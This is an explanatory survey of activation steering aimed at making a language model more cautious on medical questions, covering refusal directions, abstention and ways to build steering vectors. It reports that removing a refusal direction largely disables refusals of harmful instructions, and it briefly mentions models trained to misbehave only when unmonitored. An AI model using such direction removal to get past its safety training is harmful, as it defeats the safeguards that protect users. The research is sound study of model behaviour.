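# Activation steering for caution in one domain: methods and side effects

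## How adding a vector inside a model changes its answers

Activation steering changes a language model's output by adding a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The model's weights, the parameters set during training, stay the same, so removing the vector restores the original model. Researchers have used the technique to shift sentiment, topic, flattery, output language and the tendency to refuse requests.

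An obvious use of activation steering is to make a model more cautious on a single subject. Suppose a company runs a general assistant that answers medical questions too freely. The company wants more careful replies to requests for medical advice and unchanged replies to everything else. But the numbers that the vector alters also represent whatever else the model is computing at that moment, so a push towards caution can disturb unrelated computations.

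### From a question to the next token

A user might ask a language model, "I'm on warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes the question as tokens, which, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, can be whole words or smaller pieces. A drug name may well split into several tokens. The software also wraps the question in a chat template, extra tokens that mark where the user's text begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. The last token before the reply is therefore usually a template marker rather than part of the question.

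*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model processes text. The model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. The list then passes through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds one such list per token, called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

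A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes an update and adds it on, in two steps:

x_mid = x + Attention(x and the activations of earlier tokens)

x_new = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

This running sum is called the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues take this view of the transformer from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The attention step moves information between tokens. For each token, it forms a weighted sum over only that token and the ones before it. In the example, information about warfarin can reach the position of "ibuprofen" because warfarin comes first. By the last token of the prompt, the residual stream can hold information about the whole question. The feed-forward step then transforms each token's activation separately.

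After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's activation by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. A reply to the warfarin question is generated this way, one token at a time, so a reply that opens with "Yes" is likely to continue very differently from one that opens with "Check".

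### The intervention

Steering changes one term in the running sum. In the notation of Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, it is

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer for a chosen token, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h′ is the activation that the next layer receives. The vector must have as many numbers as the activation, which is 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. A negative α steers in the opposite direction, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Researchers most often compute v as a difference in means, which is the average activation on examples of a behaviour minus the average on examples without it.

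Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, illustrate the arithmetic with an imaginary model whose activations are single numbers. For the user's prompt "I love dogs", the activations at layer 6 are 20, 35 and 5, one for each word. The word "wedding", run through the same model, gives 36 at that layer. Adding 36 to the first word's activation raises it from 20 to 56 and leaves the other two unchanged. The later layers then compute as usual, and attention carries the change to the words that follow.

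Adding αv changes the reply in two ways. First, every layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so αv itself reaches the final multiplication. If we ignore the normalisation steps along the way, it changes a token's score by α times the dot product of v with that token's column in the final matrix. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so raising the score of "Check" by 2 relative to "Yes" multiplies the odds of "Check" against "Yes" by e², about 7.4. Second, each later layer receives an altered input and so computes a different update. Measuring this indirect effect requires running the model, because the formula does not give it.

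Turner and colleagues explain why steering works with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents features of text as directions in its activation space, and that the direction for a given feature stays roughly the same across many inputs. Older word-embedding models showed a similar pattern. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". For medical caution, the hypothesis has to hold for a feature like "being careful with this person's health", which is less clearly defined than the contrast between love and hate. The hypothesis also does not hold everywhere. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which a vector that works on some inputs has a weaker effect, no effect or even the opposite effect on others.

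### Activation addition and contrastive activation addition

In 2020 the Plug and Play Language Model used a separate classifier to push activations towards a target. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors by gradient descent, with a new search for each vector. Turner's group then developed a method that needs no optimisation, only one pair of prompts. They first described it in a post on the forum LessWrong, which the site's topic page *Activation Engineering* dates to 13 May 2023, and named it activation addition in the paper that followed in August. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, scaled the result and added it near the start of a new prompt. The model then continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".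 The vector for "Love" did not work without the subtraction.

In December 2023, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues replaced the single pair with hundreds of contrast pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Many papers cite this work as Rimsky and colleagues, after the first author's name in the 2024 conference version. Each pair is a two-option question answered once with the letter that shows the behaviour and once with the other, so the two texts differ in one token. Averaging over many pairs cancels much of the noise. The team tested seven behaviours, including refusal, on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat.

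Steering changed refusal in their multiple-choice test but barely affected it in free text. On multiple-choice questions, adding the refusal vector to the 13-billion-parameter model at multiplier 1 raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. For free text from the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated the amount of refusal on a ten-point scale. At the same multipliers, the rating was 4.62 without steering, 4.62 with the vector added and 4.60 with it subtracted. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but a shift in which letter a model prefers is still weak evidence that a patient would see a more careful reply.

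### Which layer, which tokens, how strongly

The formula leaves three settings open, including the layer at which the vector is added. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found that steering worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours in the smaller model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. When they added the layer-13 vector at other layers, the effect fell steeply around layer 17. If the vector worked mainly by directly changing the final scores, adding it at a late layer should work as well as adding it at a middle one. The drop therefore suggests that much of the effect depends on how the layers in between process the vector. Part of the drop may also occur because activations grow from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed length changes them proportionally less at later layers.

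*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) distinguishes four options in earlier research for which tokens to steer: every prompt token, only the last prompt token, every generated token, or all prompt and generated tokens. Panickssery and colleagues steered only the tokens after the prompt, which changes the reply as the model generates it but leaves the model's processing of the question unchanged. However, the first token of a reply comes from the activation at the last prompt token, so steering only generated tokens cannot change it. This matters for caution because a refusal often starts with the first word.

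The effect of a given strength also depends on which tokens the vector is added to. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis* used strengths of up to 3 for a Llama model when adding the vector to all tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 80 for either the last prompt token or the generated tokens. Some researchers also scale v to length 1 before multiplying it by the strength, while others keep its natural length, so equal strengths in different papers may not be comparable.

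In any one set-up, steering has no effect if α is too small and makes the text incoherent if α is too large. Turner and colleagues list a wedding vector at strength 100 among their failures; the output stays on weddings but includes "I don't know what i n the being of it." Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers to avoid this kind of breakdown. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that many later studies have found steering fragile and very sensitive to strength, and that one fixed value often works poorly across varied inputs.

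*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives a full specification of its steering experiment. The researchers computed a difference in means, scaled it to length 1 and added it at every token position at layer 40, halfway through the network. They had the model always pick the most probable token, which removes chance from the output, and ran it at α = 0 as a control.

### Who can steer

To steer a model, someone must be able to read and change its activations during a run. The model's developer can do this, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, on their own machines. A hospital that rents a closed model through a programming interface normally cannot. Turner and colleagues noted that such interfaces generally did not expose activations. The other requirements are modest. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector in under five minutes on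 one graphics processor, and free software libraries handle the rest, although *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two of these libraries do not yet support large models split across many processors. These limits on access and software partly explain why so much of the published evidence concerns small open models.

### Four test prompts

The company whose medical assistant answers too freely wants to change one kind of reply and keep the rest the same. Four prompts illustrate this aim.

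| Prompt | Example | Good outcome under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction question | "I'm on warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" | A more careful reply: it warns of the bleeding risk and tells the person to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking any. |
| Pharmacology exam question | "Which enzyme chiefly metabolises S-warfarin? (A) CYP2C9 (B) CYP3A4 (C) CYP2D6 (D) CYP1A2" | The correct answer, A, with no added warning. |
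| Hospital story | "Write a short story about a night nurse who spots a wrong dose on a chart." | A story as good as before, with no disclaimer and no refusal. |
| Algebra problem | "Solve 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5." | x = 11, with sound working. |

Only the drug-interaction question comes from someone about to act on the answer. The answer to the exam question is the hardest to keep unchanged, because the question needs no caution but shares a drug and much of its vocabulary with the drug-interaction question. The story shares little more than a setting with it. The algebra problem has no medical content, so any change in its answer points to general damage to the model. A flat refusal to answer the drug-interaction question would also be a poor result, since the person might then take the tablet without having seen the warning.

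### MMLU, GSM8K and perplexity

Researchers seldom test prompts like these one at a time. To check for damage they mostly rely on three standard measures.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which tests knowledge with 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, so guessing scores 25%. One subject, Professional Medicine, includes drug treatment, so MMLU overlaps with the exam prompt. The average would barely show a change in that subject. If its accuracy fell by 20 points and nothing else changed, the mean over 57 equally weighted subjects would fall by about 0.35 points. Several frontier models now score above 90%, and developers of newer ones often leave MMLU out of their reports, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found. That matters less for steering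 studies, which compare the same model with and without the vector. Panickssery and colleagues made such a comparison on a two-option version, where guessing gives 0.50. Adding the refusal vector to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.59.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which tests reasoning with 8,500 school math word problems that take two to eight steps each. GSM8K is the standard benchmark closest to the algebra prompt, and one mistake is enough to make the final answer wrong.

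Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎))

A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Researchers can have a second model score the steered model's replies, in which case a rise in perplexity suggests that the replies are less fluent, or they can have the steered model score text that people wrote, in which case a rise means that it predicts language less well. Turner and colleagues used the second method to test their wedding vector on GPT-2-XL. Perplexity fell to 0.875 of its former value on sentences about weddings and to 0.994 on unrelated ones. A medical vector would ideally show the same pattern, with a clear effect on medical text and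 almost none on other text. However, the wedding vector changed the topic rather than the level of caution, and the researchers did not examine its effect on reasoning.

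## What caution means: refusing, abstaining, hedging or redirecting

Building a steering vector for caution starts with choosing examples of cautious replies, but "cautious" can describe behaviours that would help a patient to very different degrees. An assistant can refuse to give what the person asked for. It can abstain because it lacks the knowledge, state how uncertain it is, ask for missing facts or refer the person to a clinician. It can also give a safe completion, which supplies the useful and harmless part of an answer. The table shows each behaviour as a one-line reply to the question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin.

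| Behaviour | One-line reply | Does the person learn of the bleeding risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't give medical advice." | No |
| Abstention | "I don't know whether those two drugs interact." | No |
| Stated uncertainty | "It might raise your risk of bleeding, but I'm not sure." | Only weakly |
| Request for facts | "What other medicines do you take, and have you ever had a stomach ulcer?" | No |
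| Referral | "Please ask your pharmacist or doctor before you take it." | No |
| Safe completion | "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor has agreed to it, because together they can cause serious bleeding." | Yes |

The company wants a reply that combines the safe completion with the referral. Hedging would understate a well-established danger, and abstaining would be misleading if the model can name the interaction. The model should abstain when asked about a drug too new for it to have data on, and it should ask a clarifying question when a user asks, "Can I take this with my heart pills?" Caution can also mean keeping to a correct clinical answer when the user pushes back.

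Much of the research on refusal vectors scores only whether a reply declines the request. This yes-or-no measure would give the refusal in the table a higher score than the safe completion. At least one health benchmark does score safe completion.

### Is one direction enough for refusal?

The best-known candidate for a caution vector is a refusal vector. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that a single direction, computed as a difference in means, controls refusal in chat models. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. When the researchers removed it by subtracting each activation's component along it, at every layer and token, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer.

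These results suggest an argument for using a refusal vector on medical questions. If one direction controls both refusal and the other cautious behaviours, then steering towards refusal would make medical answers more careful. Later work has tested each premise.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, examined whether one direction is enough to steer refusal. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably induce it when added and suppress it when removed, with little gain from further directions. They extracted one, two, three or five directions from 200 contrast pairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A steered reply counted as a success only if it was also coherent.

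The team studied two kinds of refusal. For refusals that come from safety training, they contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. For what they call refusal in general contexts, they paired one harmless question with both a refusing reply and a helpful one. One direction was enough to control safety refusals in both models, but five were not enough to control general refusals, which the team tested by instructing the models to refuse every request. Removing the directions left these refusals in place on Llama. On Qwen, it changed refusal behaviour but also made many replies incoherent. Directions from the safety pairs also did little to suppress general refusals.

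The warfarin question is harmless, so declining questions like it is closer to the general kind of refusal. The two sets of directions came from different kinds of contrast pair, though, one comparing prompts and the other comparing replies, so the method may account for part of the gap. The clearest failures also came from removing directions, whereas a company that wants more caution only needs to add them. The experiment therefore weakens the premise that one direction controls all refusal, but a single added vector may still be able to make a model decline.

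### Safety refusals, missing knowledge and unclear questions

Even if one vector can produce refusals, it might not affect other cautious behaviours. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals that protect someone with refusals for lack of knowledge. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. In one set, the user asks for a fictional character's phone number, which does not exist, or the number of a resident in the user's building, which is private. In the two control prompts, the user asks for the number of the Library of Congress or the building's management office.

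For each kind of refusal, the researchers computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between the prompts and their matched controls at the last prompt token. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The highest similarity at any layer was between 0.70 and 0.79 in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and versions of all three that the team had fine-tuned to make both kinds of refusal. Some of that similarity may be unrelated to refusal. In the phone-number example, both controls replace a person with an institution, and the subtraction would capture that change too.

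The overlap was also uneven. A linear classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their controls separated knowledge refusals from their own controls with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

Son and colleagues then added each direction to the fine-tuned models as they processed control prompts, which the models normally answer. Refusals rose most in Llama, where both directions had large effects on both kinds of control prompt. The rise was moderate but consistent in Qwen and small in Gemma. The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "unfortunately", so a useful warning such as "Unfortunately, ibuprofen raises your risk of bleeding" would count as a refusal.

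To find what changed the stated reason, the researchers split each direction into a shared part and a remainder. Adding the knowledge remainder shifted the model's explanation towards what it could not know or verify, and adding the safety remainder shifted it towards safety. They illustrate this with replies to one matched pair of prompts and do not measure how often it happens. They conclude that refusal is determined first and the reason for it later, in the model's late layers. Only 12 of the 213 sets concern expert judgement in medicine, law or finance, so medicine is a small part of this evidence.

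Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added unclear questions to the comparison. They use "abstention" for any withheld answer, including a safety refusal. Working mainly with Qwen3-4B, they computed a direction for each of three causes of abstention (ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety), using 64 contrast pairs per cause. An ambiguity pair might contain a question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out and the same question specifying the 2006 film. The missing-knowledge pairs replaced a real name with an invented one, and the safety pairs replaced a harmful request with a harmless one.

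The three directions had cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19, far lower than those Son's team found. They still overlap to some extent, since random vectors in the same model typically have cosine similarities within 0.02 of zero. The two studies used different models, prompts and layers, and cosine similarity depends heavily on what the contrast pairs hold constant.

Even with so little overlap, steering with the knowledge or safety direction changed abstention for both other causes, while the ambiguity direction affected questions about unknown facts but not harmful requests. In one case, the model was asked about a film character who does not exist. It was unsure without steering, but it invented an actress for the part when the researchers subtracted the safety direction. Adding directions also made the model withhold answers to questions it should have answered, for all three causes.

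One example from this study is closer to what a doctor might want. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the unsteered model gave a confident wrong answer. With the ambiguity direction added, it replied, "Please specify which bill you are referring to". A vector can therefore produce a request for missing facts, although the study's judge model would record that reply the same way as a flat refusal.

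*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the medical case, because one of its 11 directions comes from requests for unqualified professional advice. Others come from hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as a person. On Gemma-2-9B, pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Directions from different samples of the same category had similarities above 0.95, so chance does not explain the differences between categories.

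The researchers steered three models on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of each kind. With the professional-advice direction added, Gemma and Llama-3-8B refused all 200 prompts, and Qwen-7B-Chat refused 97 of the harmful prompts and all of the benign ones. Most of the other directions had nearly the same effect. Refusal rates at these steering strengths are close to the ceiling, which makes differences hard to see, but the researchers report that refusals of harmful and benign prompts also rose together at lower strengths.

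The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. A judge model classified the steered replies to 25 harmful prompts per direction. With the incomplete-request direction, 76% of Gemma's refusals and 60% of Llama's treated the request as unclear, while most of Qwen's replies were not refusals. With the professional-advice direction, 88% to 100% of each model's refusals cited safety or ethics. One such reply to a question about stealing money from an old lady ended "I am not a lawyer, and I cannot provide legal advice."

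Joad and colleagues traced this pattern to a core of features that the refusal types share. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They also found more specialised features, including a group tied to legal disclaimers. Adding a difference in means shifts the core and specialised features together.

The premise that one direction also produces the other cautious behaviours is therefore only partly true. The directions for safety refusals, abstentions and some requests for facts share a component that makes the model less likely to answer, and the rest of each direction mainly affects the reason the model gives. None of these experiments tested whether a refusal vector makes a model give the bleeding warning or send the person to a pharmacist. If the company in the example used medical or professional refusals as training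 examples, this would probably change how the model words its refusals more than how often it refuses.

### Steering expressed uncertainty

Hedging leaves the answer in place, so it might avoid this problem. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, separate the doubt that a reply expresses from the doubt that shows in the model's behaviour. They define the first, verbal uncertainty, as

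VU = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

Here P is a claim, U is the reply and C is the question. If a listener who hears "ibuprofen might raise your risk of bleeding" gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that it does, the reply's verbal uncertainty is 0.4. The second kind, semantic uncertainty, is measured by asking the model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning and calculating the entropy of the distribution across groups. It is zero if every answer means the same thing and grows as the answers vary more in meaning.

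The researchers computed a difference in means between questions that the model answered with high and with low verbal uncertainty. Adding the vector made replies more hedged in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and subtracting it made them more assertive. They then set the steering strength separately for each question:

α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty, with a minimum of 0 and a fixed maximum

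This rule applies steering only when the model's answers vary more than its wording suggests. On Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three sets of short factual questions, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of replies. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%.

After steering, 25.7% of replies were still wrong, which means that 3.4% were wrong but hedged. Hedging accounts for about a third of the fall in confident errors, and the other two thirds came from the model no longer answering. Replies that decline to answer also score as highly uncertain, so the vector may have mixed hedging with abstention from the start. The vector's direction mattered more on some data than on others. On one question set, a random vector applied in the same way reduced confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the real one reduced them to 26.2%. On another, the random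 vector achieved most of the gain, reducing confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the real one reduced them to 19.0%.

The method also misses errors that a model makes consistently, which matters for medicine. If a model's answers to warfarin patients are all that ibuprofen is fine, its semantic uncertainty is low because the answers agree. The formula then sets the steering strength near zero, which leaves the dangerous answer unchanged.

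Steering can also change a model's stated confidence without any hedging words. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) steered the confidence rating that a model gives its own answer. Adding a high-confidence vector raised the rating, and adding a low-confidence one lowered it. Steering worked at the last token of the answer but had no effect at the first. The answers were only a few tokens long and contained no words such as "maybe" or "probably", so the vector could not have come from hedged wording. Getting a model to write "I'm not sure" may therefore require a different vector from lowering its confidence score.

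### ALTSTEER: a refusal followed by an alternative

Steering a model towards refusal may not make its answers more careful. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the complaint that steering for safety tends to produce short, fixed refusals with no explanation. One of its two vectors, the refusal vector, is the difference in means between harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers. Because both groups are harmful, the subtraction removes much of the information about harmful subject matter from the vector.

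To build the alternative vector, the team gave the model harmful requests under two instructions. One was to give a short refusal, a reason and one safe alternative, and the other was to give only a short refusal. The difference in mean activations gives a direction for the extra help. The team then subtracted this direction's component along the refusal vector, so that adding it would not simply cause more refusal.

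During generation, both vectors enter the residual stream at one middle layer:

h′ = h + λ_ref(i) v_ref + λ_alt(i) v_alt

λ_ref(i) = λ_ref(0) × (1 − √(i/T))

λ_alt(i) = λ_alt(0) × (1 + √(i/T))

Here i is the number of tokens generated so far and T is the maximum length, 512 tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal strength starts at 1.5 and the alternative strength at 1.0. By token 128 they are 0.75 and 1.5, and at the end they would reach 0 and 2.0. The activations' alignment with the refusal vector was also highest at the start. It crossed zero around token 25, about where the replies turned from "I can't provide" to "However, I can provide".

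A gate averages the cosine similarity between the prompt's last-token activation and the refusal vector over all layers, and turns steering on only if the average is positive. The team tested the method on 1,345 harmful requests from four datasets, on GSM8K, and on 250 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of requests that sound risky but are safe. Each cell in the table gives the result without steering and then with ALTSTEER.

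| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to harmful requests that offer an alternative or explanation | 24.5% → 74.6% | 89.8% → 90.3% |
| Share of those replies that contain unsafe content | 8.6% → 18.0% | 6.1% → 8.0% |
| Replies to harmful requests with a safe alternative | 22.4% → 61.1% | 84.3% → 83.1% |
| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 93.6% → 93.6% | 96.8% → 95.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 74.6% → 74.3% | 82.9% → 83.2% |

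The gain on Llama is large, but Qwen already offered alternatives to most harmful requests and gained nothing. Llama's replies that offered an alternative but also included unsafe content rose from about 2% to about 13% of its replies to harmful requests. The medical equivalent would be a reply that warns against a combination of drugs and then suggests a dose anyway.

Both vectors mattered, as did the timing of the switch between them. With the alternative vector alone, 24.9% of the replies that offered an alternative contained unsafe content, compared with 18.0% for the full method. In a separate test with the gate off, the team applied only the refusal vector until the end of the first sentence and then only the alternative vector. Only 11 or 12% of replies combined a refusal with an alternative, compared with 80% or more with the gradual schedule. The first sentence seems to determine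 much of the rest of the reply, so a sudden switch after it comes too late.

With the refusal vector alone, 24.4% of Llama's replies offered an alternative or explanation, compared with 24.5% without steering. This is the most direct evidence against treating a refusal vector as a caution vector, because steering towards refusal did not make replies more likely to include the content that distinguishes a safe completion from a bare refusal.

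ALTSTEER as published would probably not help with the warfarin question. Its gate opens when the model's activations already lean towards refusal, but the company's assistant answers such questions freely. The alternative vector also comes from explanations of why a request is unsafe to fulfil, which would not suit a patient asking about a headache. The design could still work if a developer built the vector from careful and careless answers to real medical questions, such as answers with and without the bleeding warning.

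## Building a caution vector

To build a caution vector, a developer turns the difference between a model's activations on two sets of texts into one list of numbers, then chooses a layer and a strength at which to add it. The choice of texts matters because the later steps cannot recover a distinction that the texts do not contain, and most of them cannot remove an unintended one.

### Contrast pairs

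For the medical assistant, both texts in a contrast pair could contain the same question about warfarin and ibuprofen. One reply would warn of bleeding, and the other would say the combination is fine. The most closely matched pairs differ in a single word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 subjects for each concept.

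A bleeding warning takes more than one word, so pairs for caution need whole replies. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had the model answer each question twice, once under an instruction to show a behaviour and once under an instruction to show its opposite. They then deleted the instructions, ran each question and reply through the model again, and recorded the activations. The company could do the same with the instructions "warn of any serious risk and say whom to ask" and "answer without warnings".

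Self-descriptions such as "I am a careful assistant" are easier to collect, but a vector built from them could make an assistant describe itself as careful without changing its answers about warfarin. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of extracting a steering vector on four open models. They applied each vector at the same strength while a model filled in a questionnaire about risk and while it performed a risk-taking task. The directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed behavior in the task.

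The developer also has to decide which token's activation to record. If two texts share a question and differ only in the reply, their activations at the last prompt token are identical, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Subtracting them gives zero, so the developer has to record activations from the reply instead, either at its last token or averaged over all its tokens. The last prompt token works only if the prompts differ, for example in the instruction or the request.

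### A three-number example

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show how a badly chosen comparison goes wrong. Suppose the first number records how medical a text is, the second how cautious it is, and the third some other property.

| Text | Topic | Caution | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, cautious | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Medical, plain | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| General, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

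A developer might collect careful medical replies and compare them with ordinary chat. The subtraction gives

(3, 2, 0) − (0, 0, 0) = (3, 2, 0)

This vector is mostly about topic. Its cosine similarity is 0.83 with the topic axis and only 0.55 with the caution axis. Adding it to the algebra prompt, which sits at (0, 0, 0), would move that prompt to the position of a cautious medical text. Comparing the careful medical replies with plain medical replies gives

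(3, 2, 0) − (3, 0, 0) = (0, 2, 0)

The subtraction cancels the topic and leaves only caution. But if careful replies also tend to be longer, and the third number records length, the careful text might be at (3, 2, 1). The same subtraction would then give (0, 2, 1), and steering with this vector would make replies longer as well as more careful.

Both sides of a pair should therefore match in topic, length and format, and differ only in caution. The questions should vary across pairs so that the details of any one drug average out. Matching the topic removes medicine from the vector, but the vector still affects prompts that aren't about medicine. For example, adding (0, 2, 0) to the algebra prompt makes it more "cautious" too.

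In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately skewed the topics in the data used to train steering vectors. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the training instructions into five topic groups. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group. With the skewed set, the steering vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, and its steering score fell 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. When they subtracted the vector's component along the topic direction, the score recovered to 0.583.

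That repair needs a known topic direction, and unwanted differences often have no label. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as differences that can enter a vector. Its method steers models between related words, such as from "hospital" to "clinic", using pairs of clue lists with one list for each word. Both lists start with clues that fit either word, such as "doctor" and "patient", and then add clues that fit only one, such as "ward" or "checkup". The method discards pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens. About a quarter of the machine-written pairs pass this and the other filters.

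Short artificial pairs can work better than realistic ones. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (November 2026), Wang, Hsu and colleagues examined how GPT-6 Astra had improved the mathematics of a small Qwen model that tended to loop, and showed that Astra's edit amounted to a form of activation steering. Astra had built its direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition. This worked substantially better than a direction built from the model's real outputs, possibly because real outputs differ in many ways besides the looping.

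Discarding outlier pairs afterwards is less reliable. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes a concept for which two of five pairs disagreed with the rest and caused incoherent text at high steering strengths. Dropping those two gave the better vector in 67% of matched comparisons. But on the larger Gemma 3 27B, the same filter made steering worse for that concept because it removed useful variety.

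### Four ways to compute the vector

The formula for difference in means, the usual method, is

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x⁻)

Here h(x⁺) is the activation for a cautious text, h(x⁻) is the activation for a plain one, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of cautious and plain texts. If the texts come in pairs, averaging the difference within each pair gives the same vector. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour, all written from one template.

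The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most. A developer subtracts the overall mean h̄ from every activation and finds

v = the unit vector w that maximises Σ (w · (hᵢ − h̄))²

Principal component analysis does not use information about which texts are cautious, so it finds the direction along which the texts vary most. For the three texts in the example, it gives (0.91, 0.42, 0), which is again mostly topic. For the two medical texts alone, it gives (0, 1, 0). The component's sign is arbitrary, so the developer has to check which direction along it increases caution. One variant takes the principal component of the differences between paired texts, which removes whatever the two texts in each pair share.

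Neither difference in means nor principal components is consistently better. On Gemma-2-9B, Xenos and colleagues scored difference in means at 0.48 out of 2 on AxBench and a method based on principal components at 0.53. On personality traits, difference in means did better, scoring 77.2 out of 100 against 72.7. The researchers' own method scored highest on both, at 0.84 and 82.4. It subtracts the average of the means for all the concepts in the dataset from the mean for the target concept. It then keeps only the part of this difference that lies along directions in which the target's examples vary much more than the other examples do. A company could use this method for medical caution only if it also had examples of other behaviours with the same unwanted variation.

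A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to tell cautious activations from plain ones:

P(cautious | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the predicted probabilities fit the labels, and the developer then uses w as the steering vector. However, a direction that separates two sets of activations may not be one that later layers use to write the reply. Hundia and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which differences in means had more causal influence on a model's behaviour than the directions of other probes. Probes can also be used to check data. AutoLexSteer drops a pair of word lists if a probe cannot separate the two sides well enough, since their difference is then unlikely to carry the intended meaning.

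The fourth method skips the comparison of activations. The developer writes the desired replies and uses gradient descent, the procedure that also trains a model's weights, to find a vector that makes those replies more probable:

v = the vector that maximises Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, v) − β × KL

Here yᵢ is the desired reply to prompt xᵢ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the steered model's predictions have moved from reference predictions, and β sets the penalty for that movement. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a version that trains the vector on one example to maximise or minimise the probability of one target text. In a test on models trained to misbehave only when unmonitored, a vector trained on a single prompt also affected behaviour on other prompts.

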